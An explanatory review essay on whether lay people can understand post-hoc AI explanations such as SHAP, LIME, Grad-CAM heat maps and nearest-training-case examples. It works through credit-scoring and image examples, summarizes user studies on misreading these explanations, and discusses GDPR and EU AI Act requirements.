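# Can lay recipients understand explanations of AI predictions? Feature attributions and nearest training cases

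## What these explanations are and what it means to understand one

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It learns from training data, which are examples already labeled with their categories, and then categorizes new inputs. Many classifiers are neural networks, which contain too many numbers for anyone to follow a calculation from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore develop separate methods for explaining predictions. An explanation is post-hoc if such a method computes it after the classifier has been trained.

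A classifier trained on thousands of chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled as pneumonia or no pneumonia is given a new X-ray and returns "pneumonia" with a confidence score of 0.92. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that the model assigns to its own answer, and it can be high even when the answer is wrong. The post-hoc explanation might be a patch of red over the lower right lung, or three training X-rays that the model represents as similar, all labelled pneumonia.

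Both kinds of explanation also apply to tables of data. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) trained models on a public diabetes dataset in which each row lists eight measurements for one person. They dropped the number of pregnancies, because it is specific to one gender, and kept the other seven, including glucose, insulin, body mass index and age. The models predict whether a person's risk of diabetes is high or low. An explanation of one prediction could give each measurement a score, such as +0.31 for glucose, +0.12 for body mass index and −0.04 for age, or it could show the rows for a few people in the training data and whether they had diabetes.

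Each of these explanations concerns a single prediction. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* calls such explanations local and explanations of the whole model global. It also distinguishes post-hoc methods from models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees.

### The two families

A feature attribution scores each part of the input (a table column, a word, a pixel) by how much it counted towards the prediction. Some methods give negative scores to evidence against the prediction, while others report only the evidence in its favour. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people interpret such scores, used both kinds. LIME and methods built on Shapley values are common choices for tables, and Grad-CAM is common for images. On an image or a curve, the scores are shown as colours in a heat map, also called a saliency map. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence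 enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a network that detects left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. One would expect the heat map to highlight the QRS, the sharp spike that each heartbeat leaves on the recording.

A nearest-case explanation uses training examples instead of scores. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers on the way to its prediction, and inputs with similar lists are similar to the model. To explain a prediction about a new X-ray, the method finds the training examples whose lists are closest to the X-ray's and shows one or more of them with their labels. The recipient has to work out what the cases have in common. A related design builds the comparison into the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made a classifier that gives each input the category of the closest stored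 prototype, so the resemblance produces the prediction. In the post-hoc version, the search runs after the prediction, and the resemblance it finds may or may not have determined that prediction.

### Two ways of being lay

A patient looking at the red patch on her X-ray usually cannot read X-rays, so she does not know whether the patch covers diseased tissue. She also usually knows little about machine learning, so she does not know how a program chose the colour. Her physician can read the X-ray but typically also knows little about machine learning.

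How much that matters depends on the output. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* points out that a physician need not follow a network's steps when the result can be inspected by eye, as with segmentation, where the program outlines an organ. A diagnosis or prognosis is harder to inspect. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* recommends including AI training in medical education for this reason, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* says that both physicians and patients have trouble with AI explanations. *XALIGN* (2026) provides a small example from outside medicine. It tested a tool that displays feature attributions next to rules extracted from the model. Participants with a background in explanation methods could connect the two displays fairly readily, but the one meteorology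 expert, who knew less about such methods, found the link less intuitive.

Experiments tend to blur the distinction. Many recruit members of the public online and choose a subject in which expertise hardly matters. *CoAX* used wine quality, forest cover and personal income, in part to limit the influence of prior knowledge. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of meals because nutrition is familiar to a general audience. Someone who judges whether a meal is fatty is lay in machine learning but fairly competent in the subject, which puts them closer to the physician than to the patient. Hase and Bansal tested only undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics because their explanations, though meant to make a model understandable, relied on conditional probabilities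 and other quantitative ideas.

### Four abilities that "understanding" can mean

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) found that researchers still have no common definition of understanding. It adopted an account based on abilities, in which a person understands something if they have one or more of the abilities associated with understanding it. Four of these abilities are worth distinguishing for the recipient of an explanation.

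The most modest kind of understanding is being able to say what the explanation shows, for example that the red patch covers the lower right lung or that glucose has the highest score. A person may also know the explanation's scope, meaning which conclusions it supports and which it doesn't. The patch marks a place, for example, but doesn't show whether the model responded to brightness, texture or an edge there. A person may also be able to judge whether the prediction is right, in this case whether the patient has pneumonia. Finally, a person may be able to judge whether the explanation is true of the model, in this case whether the pixels under the patch really produced the 0.92. Researchers call this property correctness, faithfulness or fidelity, and it is separate from whether the diagnosis is correct.

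Not everyone needs all four. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to recommend loans. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change and may be content with the few most influential factors. An employee who checks for illegal discrimination needs an explanation that is true of the model down to small details, because one that wrongly leaves out gender would hide what the employee is looking for.

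Suppose now that the patient with the red patch has heart failure, not pneumonia, and the white area in her lung is fluid. The map neatly covers the white area. She can easily say what it shows, but she has no way to tell that the diagnosis is wrong. A good radiologist might reject the diagnosis but still wouldn't know whether the map correctly shows what the model relied on. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that maps that agree with clinical intuition are particularly dangerous because they can hide a fragile model. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that clinicians may accept a wrong classification because it comes with an appealing graphic. Both papers are reviews, and neither passage reports a measured effect to support its warning.

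An explanation can also be true of the model but look wrong. Some chest X-rays carry a marker showing that staff used a portable machine, which generally means the patient is sicker. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that some COVID-19 models used this marker to predict bad outcomes. A heat map that highlights the marker looks absurd, but it correctly shows what the model used, and the prediction may even be right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses the word plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and notes that an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both.

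### How experiments measure understanding

Comprehension questions test whether people know what an explanation shows and what it leaves out. Xuan and colleagues gave 200 people in the United Kingdom an explanation and a statement about it, and asked them to answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to a model that predicts diabetes risk. The chart is enough to judge whether the model uses all seven measurements and relies most on glucose, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. This is because it shows how much each measurement matters without showing whether an increase raises or lowers the prediction. Participants were better at understanding the information in the chart than at recognising what was missing, and people who read too much into an explanation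 tended to be overconfident. Faulty explanations cannot have caused these mistakes, because Xuan and colleagues chose models simple enough to be explained exactly.

A participant can answer all such questions correctly even if the prediction is wrong or the chart misrepresents the model. The test also probably overstates participants' understanding, because the printed option "cannot infer" reminds them of a possibility that might not occur to a patient at home.

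In an error-detection test, people judge whether the model's prediction is right. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave an answer, which was wrong in a quarter of cases, along with either four plates it supposedly treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had supposedly recognised. Participants recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates than with the ingredient lists. People who know about food can catch a wrong answer without any explanation, so the experiment also included one group that saw only the AI's answers and another that had no AI. A person who rejects every answer also catches every error, so researchers need to count the right answers people accept as well as the errors they catch. The most important failure here is overreliance, which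 means accepting a prediction when it is wrong. Error detection doesn't show whether an explanation is true of the model, and this experiment had no trained model to explain.

In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a simple form in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The idea is that someone who understands how a model works should also be able to predict its mistakes. Hase and Bansal found that participants can too easily pass this simple test without understanding the model. Some explanations contain the model's output, so participants can read it off. An accurate model mostly outputs the true answer, so participants who ignore the model and answer the question themselves will also score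 well.

Their own test avoided both problems. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new inputs, then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. The test items never included the explained examples and were balanced between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Few of the five explanation methods they tried clearly improved participants' predictions.

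Even the improved test has limits. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) observes that simulation tests measure faithfulness and intelligibility together, so a low score does not show whether the explanation was false or merely unclear. A high score can also mislead. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that replicating a process does not imply understanding it, and in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some participants predicted a simulated AI well but named the wrong rule when asked how it decided. Buçinca and colleagues object that forward simulation forces people to attend to the AI and its explanation, which they may not do when making their own decisions. In their study, results from the prediction task did not carry over to actual decisions.

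The easiest measure is to ask people how well they understood. Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings of an explanation's quality predicted how much it helped. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, participants who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the similar plates, while participants who had to decide for themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though they recognised fewer errors with them. Self-reported ratings are weak evidence of understanding, though they may still indicate whether people will bother to look at an explanation.

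None of these measures directly tests whether a person can tell a true explanation from a false one. Forward simulation comes closest, but it assumes the explanation is true.

### Why the recipient has no answer key

A laboratory result or a later scan can show that a diagnosis of pneumonia was wrong and that the patient had fluid in the lung instead. The red patch cannot be checked this way, because no fact about the patient shows which pixels drove the calculation. Baer and colleagues note that evaluations of explanations normally have no ground truth, and that users cannot verify whether the explanations they receive are correct.

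People with access to the model can test an explanation by blanking out the highlighted pixels and checking whether the confidence score falls. But the result depends on how they blank them out, and different tests of correctness can disagree about the same explanation. The patient sees only the picture, so she cannot run these tests. A second explanation method would not settle the question for her, since methods can contradict each other too. With nearest cases, she can see that three X-rays look like hers, but she cannot see why the model placed them close together, because that depends on lists of numbers she is not shown. Researchers who want to know the right answer in advance have to invent data whose rule they already know. Non-experts also seem to want a way to check explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes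 a study in which they asked to be told whether an explanation was correct.

It is reasonable to expect lay people to cope with these explanations anyway, because they reason from examples all the time and anyone with normal sight can find a highlighted region. *Comparables XAI* (2026) argues that examples are inherently simple and easy to relate to, whereas many other explanations require numeracy and practice with graphs. On this view, the patient can notice when something looks off and ask her doctor about it without knowing how neural networks work.

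The case against is that she can compare the patch with the lung, or the three X-rays with her own, but she can't compare either with what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that an explanation can convince people of a prediction whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. She can notice a problem when a map highlights a corner of the film, or when the neighbours are plainly different from her case. But she can't tell a map that highlights the lung by accident from one that highlights it because the model relied on it.

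## A credit application explained by feature scores

An explanation of a loan decision is easier to read than an explanation of an X-ray prediction in one respect, because every part of a loan application already has a name. A loan applicant who reads "income +17.5" knows what income is, while the patient shown the red patch may not know what it covers. If lay recipients can use feature attributions at all, they should be able to use a table like this.

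Suppose a bank's model scores applications from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 75. The average score is 50. One applicant scores 70, so the bank turns her down. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only two columns, her income and the number of accounts she has open with other lenders. The bank can explain her score with LIME or SHAP, the two best-known methods for tables. Both swap some of her values for other people's and record what the model returns. The average results are:

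| Values kept from her application | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Number of accounts only | 45 |
| Both | 70 |

### How LIME and SHAP turn these numbers into an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and "model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It gives every copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. Then it fits a simple model to the results, usually a starting value plus one number per feature, in such a way that errors on the heavily weighted copies count for more. Those numbers are the explanation. (On an X-ray, the altered copies are versions of the image with patches blanked out.)

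Suppose LIME makes equally many copies of each kind in the table. It gives a weight of 4 to copies that keep both of her values, 2 to copies that keep one, and 1 to copies that keep neither. The simple model that fits best starts at 43.3, adds 20 for income and adds 5 for the accounts. The total is 68.3, not 70, because no sum of this kind can reproduce all four numbers. Equal weights would change the scores to 17.5 for income and 2.5 for the accounts, even though the bank's model is the same.

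SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, takes its weights from a result that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Shapley asked how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the 20-point difference between the average score and the applicant's. SHAP starts with none of her values, adds them one at a time and measures how much each one changes the score. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

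Two features can come in two orders. If income comes first, it raises the score from 50 to 60, and the accounts then raise it from 60 to 70. If the accounts come first, they lower the score from 50 to 45, and income then raises it from 45 to 70. The averages, called Shapley values, are:

- Income: (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5
- Accounts: (−5 + 10) / 2 = 2.5

They add up to 20, which is exactly the rise from the average score to hers. For n features, the value of feature i is:

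φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's average score when it gets the applicant's values for the features in S and other people's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Seven features have 5,040 possible orders, so software often estimates the average over orders or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

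LIME's numbers added up to less than the applicant's score, whereas SHAP's add up to the full score. But the applicant sees only SHAP's 2.5 for her number of accounts, which is the average of two opposite effects. Her number of accounts lowers the score by 5 when considered alone and raises it by 10 when considered together with her income.

Another bank's model might return 67.5 for income alone, 52.5 for accounts alone and 70 for both. In that model, the accounts add 2.5 whether or not her income is included. SHAP again gives 17.5 and 2.5, so she could not tell from her explanation which of the two models had scored her.

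### What a reader may wrongly conclude

The applicant is five points short of a loan and wants to know what to do about it. Opening another account might raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The 2.5 for her accounts comes from comparing the accounts she has with those other people have, and the calculation doesn't test the effect of adding one. She may still decide to open another because she sees that her accounts count in her favour.

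In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) examine this reading using the example of a doctor whose model predicts chronic heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has a SHAP value of −0.22. A plot of the whole dataset shows that the SHAP values for age rise as age increases and reach about zero at 53. This seems to imply that the same patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53, and that predicted risk generally rises with age.

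Neither conclusion is safe. In one case from Günther and colleagues, the SHAP values for age rose across a group of similar patients, but the predicted risk fell when they changed one patient's age and nothing else in the record. This can happen because changing age also changes the SHAP values of the other features. Among patients with exercise-induced angina (chest pain during effort), the SHAP value for angina ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so it must depend on something else in the record, possibly age. The plot for age doesn't show how age affects the SHAP values of other features. It can be read as the effect of age only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each feature and no feature alters the effect of another. Of the two banks' models, only the second is additive.

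Similar people can also get different explanations. Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP values for age of one patient and the 50 most similar patients in the data. Some were positive and others negative, even among patients of nearly the same age. A person's SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so if a model's predictions vary sharply between similar people, at least some of the SHAP values must vary sharply too. Two friends with similar finances could therefore find that having the same number of accounts counted for one and against the other, even though the calculation was correct.

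Finally, a reader may take the scores for causes of repayment. SHAP swaps the model's inputs and records how its output responds, so the scores show what causes the model's prediction, not why people repay loans. Suppose people with several accounts tend to repay because careful lenders have already vetted them. Opening another account would not make the applicant any more reliable. Günther and colleagues warn the doctor in their example against the same mistake. SHAP values help the doctor decide whether to trust a prediction, but they do not show how age and heart disease are related in real patients.

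A change in the real world also rarely affects only one feature. The same paper describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her she would get the loan if she had $14,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would reverse the decision. She plans to save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she has the money, and the explanation doesn't guarantee that the model will approve a 34-year-old with $14,000.

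Günther and colleagues propose that providers of explanations state each explanation's limits alongside it, on an "explanation card." One card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, includes advice for a rejected applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account, but a new job or another dependent could change the outcome.

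Günther and colleagues' card for SHAP is harder to read than the one for loans, and they admit that it is more technical. It plots the values for similar patients inside a dotted band, which marks the largest rise and fall in the prediction when one patient's age changes. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. They leave it to future work to test whether either card prevents mistakes.

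### What readers infer in experiments

The arithmetic shows which conclusions would be wrong, but not whether people draw them. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested a related question, whether people who see SHAP values overestimate how well they understand the model. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil, who named it in 2002, found that people rate their understanding of a device or natural phenomenon lower once they have to explain it.

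Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default. The display looked like a spreadsheet with 16 loan requests. A cell was red if its value raised the predicted risk above the baseline of 32%, and blue if it lowered the risk. Pointing at a cell showed the size of the effect. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also call up new requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

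Forty people, mostly young and from a university mailing list, took part with a moderator present. Another 107, all with degrees, took part alone through a crowdworking site. In both groups most said they had no practical knowledge of AI, and the researchers did not look for people with experience in lending. Participants rated their own understanding at several points, on a scale from 1 (able to name the features the model uses) to 7 (knowing how much each value counts and how the features interact).

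| Point at which they rated themselves | With a moderator (40) | Alone (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test used forward simulation. For each of six borrowers, participants chose which of five ranges the model's prediction fell into. In two more questions, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest predicted risk out of three. On average, they got 2.85 out of eight questions right with a moderator and 2.66 alone, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but much less than ratings well above the middle of the scale would suggest.

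It is harder to say how much of this SHAP caused. The people who worked alone rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanation, and the SHAP values added less than half a point, so most of their confidence came from somewhere else. All participants saw the explanations before the test, so the scores cannot show whether people would have done worse without them. And almost anyone who learns that they got three questions out of eight right will lower their rating. The drop among moderated participants after they wrote down how the model works is better evidence for an illusion, because nobody had yet told them they were wrong. The people who worked alone showed no significant drop at that stage, and they also spent less time on the task.

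Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. Some made the first mistake described above, assuming that a feature pushes the prediction steadily in one direction, and called the AI illogical when a borrower broke the pattern. All six noticed that features interact, but they often misjudged how much.

People who know some machine learning still have this difficulty. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, most of whom had never used a method such as LIME. A neural network classified Boston apartments as low, medium or high in price. In a trial run, participants' own ideas about factors such as crime rates had influenced how they read the explanations, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5 for the main study. This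 tests chart reading more directly, but it also removes a loan applicant's advantage of knowing what the features mean.

Each person studied three apartments explained by LIME or by SHAP, then answered questions about how the features affected the prediction for two new ones. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1. The SHAP group averaged 8.18 on the apartment the model classified more confidently and 5.55 on the one nearer the decision boundary, where the model switches from one category to another. The LIME group averaged 5.42 and 6.0, not a significant difference. The test had only one apartment at each distance from the boundary, so something else about the second one could explain the SHAP group's lower score. But if the result holds, it is bad news for applicants like the one with 70 points, who just miss a loan and so are near the boundary.

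Jalali and colleagues also found more ordinary causes of confusion. SHAP's plots had long bars even when every feature contributed little, and people who overlooked the scale thought those features were important. LIME described the same feature with different ranges for different apartments, such as "below 0.26" for one and "between 0.26 and 0.36" for another, and participants could not see why. The researchers asked 20 participants which apartment had been harder. Fifteen named the first, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second correctly.

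The participants also tried to predict the model's output for two apartments that it misclassified. At first they were right in 15 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME. Random guessing among the three categories would be right a third of the time. After they saw explanations of other misclassified apartments and of apartments near the boundary, they were right in 23 attempts with SHAP and 31 with LIME. The test apartments were the same both times, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

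These two experiments don't show whether readers fail to understand what is on the chart or infer things that are not there. Xuan and colleagues tested the second possibility in 2024 with their "cannot infer" option. They compared feature importance charts with three other kinds of explanation: a diagram of the model's structure, a picture of its decision boundary (where its decisions change), and a counterfactual. People understood the charts and decision boundary pictures best, but also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Counterfactuals and diagrams were harder to understand but misled fewer people.

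Two years later, part of the same team studied the question with a more opaque model, a neural network. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained the network on six features of applicants for home equity credit, and presented it to participants as a model that decides whether to raise a credit card limit. In interviews, nine people looked at three explanations of one applicant's result: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the applicant's score changes as one feature varies. The interviewers asked them for information, only some of which was in the explanations.

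Participants generally read what the explanations showed correctly. When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they often made one up without noticing. Some, for example, judged how important a feature was from the shape of its curve. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations leaky because they hide how they were computed, even though a reader needs those details to know what follows from them. Similarly, the applicant with 2.5 points for her accounts would have to know about the averaging over orders, which her chart leaves out, to see why she shouldn't simply open another account.

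Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the finding agrees with the 2024 experiment on 200 people and simpler models, and with what Chromik and colleagues heard from participants who assumed steady effects. The problem remains when a neural network replaces a random forest, and there is little reason to expect otherwise, because the reader sees the same kind of chart either way.

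### Context, added text and conversation

A defender of feature scores could argue that lay people would use them correctly if the charts were clearer. People also misread badly designed bank statements, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot understand money. Participants in these studies had to cope with coded names, shifting scales and colours that needed a legend.

*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* describes a study by Bove and colleagues with 80 people in an insurance scenario. They tested adding contextual information to the feature scores, ways of exploring the scores, or both. Each addition made people more satisfied. Contextual information also had a positive effect on measured understanding that was close to statistically significant but did not reach it, and combining the two additions brought no further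 benefit. A larger study might find a real effect of context. Here, satisfaction improved more clearly than understanding did, much as in the experiments with meals, where people preferred the explanations that helped them less.

Another addition is written text, which language models can now produce automatically. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o SHAP charts, along with descriptions of the features and the model's purpose, and asked it for an explanation in everyday language. The model they explained predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Five people without medical training and two doctors rated how understandable the results were, from 1 to 5. The lay participants' average rating was 1.55 for the charts alone, 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with the tailored text. The doctors' ratings rose from 3.25 to 4.2.

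Seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and nobody tested what they had understood. The texts also give some reason for concern. One says that a high level of the enzyme GGT may be due to alcohol, although the predictive model had no information about drinking. Another passage takes a high level of the enzyme AST as a sign of possible liver damage, which may be medically sound but is not something a SHAP value shows. Text like this is easier to read than a bar chart because it adds a causal explanation that the chart lacks, but a lay reader can't tell which parts came from the model. Dwiyanti and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own, and they had to add instructions to prevent this.

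Interaction deals more directly with the mistake about raising a feature, because the applicant can type in one more account and watch her score change instead of guessing from the 2.5. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, gave 15 people a page that showed a sample patient's risk of type 2 diabetes, with a chart of the factors that pushed it above or below the average. Participants could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status, and the prediction and chart updated. They rated how well they understood each part of the page, and the researchers compared these ratings with their interview answers. People often understood the page better than they had thought, although unfamiliar terms, unclear wording about risk and a lack of information about the inputs still made it harder to understand.

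This looks like the opposite of what Chromik and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies asked participants to do different things. Ngai and colleagues mainly asked what the page showed and how changes to the inputs affected the risk, and participants had just watched those changes happen. Chromik and colleagues asked people to predict the model's output for new borrowers. Their participants could also test the model on borrowers they made up, but still overestimated what they knew. Ngai and colleagues also recruited classmates, lab members and relatives, with an average age of 28, who may be more at ease with such a page than most patients.

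A slider also doesn't show what causes an outcome. When a patient lowers the weight on the page, the model returns a prediction for a lighter person with the same blood results, but a patient who actually lost weight would probably have different blood results too.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested whether more explanations can correct a misreading. In their interviews, participants who had gone beyond the first explanation could get others through a dashboard and a chatbot. The chatbot used a language model only to interpret the question and choose a suitable method, which then ran on the actual credit model, so the numbers were real. Neither tool reliably corrected the earlier mistakes. This makes sense, because if the applicant thinks the 2.5 shows what another account would do, a chatbot can give her a curve that does show it, but she may still read the 2.5 the same way.

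They therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question that the explanation on the screen cannot answer, the chatbot says so, explains why, and then supplies an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both for SHAP charts and for the curves.

This remedy has the best evidence of those tried so far, because the researchers measured the mistake itself rather than how people felt about the explanation. The result also suggests that the defender of feature scores is partly right, since what people see beside a score affects how they read it. But the successful display worked by stating what the chart could not show, and the charts themselves already followed established designs. The study also tested only whether people knew an explanation's scope, not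 whether they could judge the prediction or tell if the explanation was correct.

### What European law asks of an explanation

A bank in the European Union has a legal reason to care whether customers understand its explanations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people certain rights when a fully automated decision affects them significantly, including the right to contest it. A customer who doesn't understand why the bank refused credit can hardly contest the refusal.

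In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of credit decisions. The experts played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that used a random forest to decide on credit and explained its decisions with SHAP plots, counterfactual examples and if-then rules. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They know the law well, so they are lay recipients only in the sense that they don't specialize in machine learning.

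The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They cared most about whether an explanation would allow customers to exercise their rights. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods satisfied the GDPR. The sample is small and the researchers chose it deliberately, so the study shows how some specialists reason, not how a court would decide.

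In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided part of this question in the case of a customer in Austria, to whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the Court, this means that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

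The judgment does not mention SHAP, but the applicant's two numbers would fall short of it. They are concise and she can read them, but they do not show how different data would have changed the result, though many readers think they do. A counterfactual explanation fits the Court's suggestion better, provided the bank also says when the advice stops being valid. The reference to principles "actually applied" also implies that an explanation must accurately describe the model, which an applicant cannot check.

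The EU's AI Act, which lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, adds further duties. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right. Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Lawmakers have postponed this duty for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, as Günther and colleagues set out. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a bank to test whether its customers understand the explanations they receive.

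## Photographs explained by a heat map or by three similar pictures

Pixels in a photograph have no names, unlike the fields in a loan application, so people can't interpret a score for a single pixel. Explanations of image classifiers are therefore usually heat maps or a few similar pictures.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared the two kinds of explanation on the same photographs. One shows a bee eater, which the classifier labelled "lorikeet", a kind of parrot, with 20% confidence. Participants had to decide whether the label was right. Some saw a heat map over the bird, and others saw three photographs of lorikeets.

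### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

The best-known of their heat maps came from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values wherever the picture contains the pattern the filter responds to. In the last convolutional layer, these patterns can be parts of objects, and the grid still records where they are. The layers after it usually discard the grid and compute one score for each category.

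Grad-CAM works in five steps:

1. Take the activation maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. For every cell of every map, compute the gradient of the predicted category's score, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map. The average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative sums with zero.
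5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

Suppose the last layer has only two filters, and each map has four cells. One filter responds to curved beaks. Its gradients for "lorikeet" are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The other responds to leaves and has a weight of −0.2.

| Cell | Beak map | Leaf map | 0.5 × beak − 0.2 × leaf | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
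| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In general, if Aₖ is the activation map of filter k, y is the category's score and Z is the number of cells, then:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

The first sum runs over all cells (i, j) and the second over all filters. Because the same weight applies to a whole map, a cell can light up even if the score hardly depends on the filter at that spot. The grid is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it has 14 by 14 cells, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outline of the red patch comes from enlarging the grid.

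The top right cell in the example is the warmest because of a beak, but the reader sees only a warm corner. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, object that heat maps show where the evidence is but not what kind of structure it is. Their method gives Shapley values to shapes, such as a small circle or a large elongated structure, and can put the result into words. They report that participants in their user study found the explanations easy to use and preferred them to standard ones, though neither finding shows what people understood. Grad-CAM, published ten years earlier, is still one of the methods they compare theirs with, and they apply it to a vision transformer as well as to convolutional networks.

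Perturbation methods, such as LIME, test the model on altered copies of the picture and need no gradients or activation maps. Extremal Perturbation, which Nguyen and colleagues also tested, searches for the small share of pixels that gives the predicted category the highest score when the other pixels are hidden.

Two methods of making heat maps can disagree about the same prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps they made by covering one patch of the image at a time. Over 2,510 images the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked all parts of the picture in the same order of importance. Older methods scored lower, and they conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful. They may be right, but with a correlation this low the two maps can still differ considerably in what they highlight.

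### How the search finds three similar pictures

The nearest-case explanation starts from the same layer. It represents each photograph as a list of all the numbers in its activation maps, and the distance between two photographs is the square root of the summed squared differences between their lists. (Some methods weight the numbers by their importance to the prediction instead of counting them equally.) Nguyen and colleagues chose this layer because it worked best of the four they tried in a pilot study.

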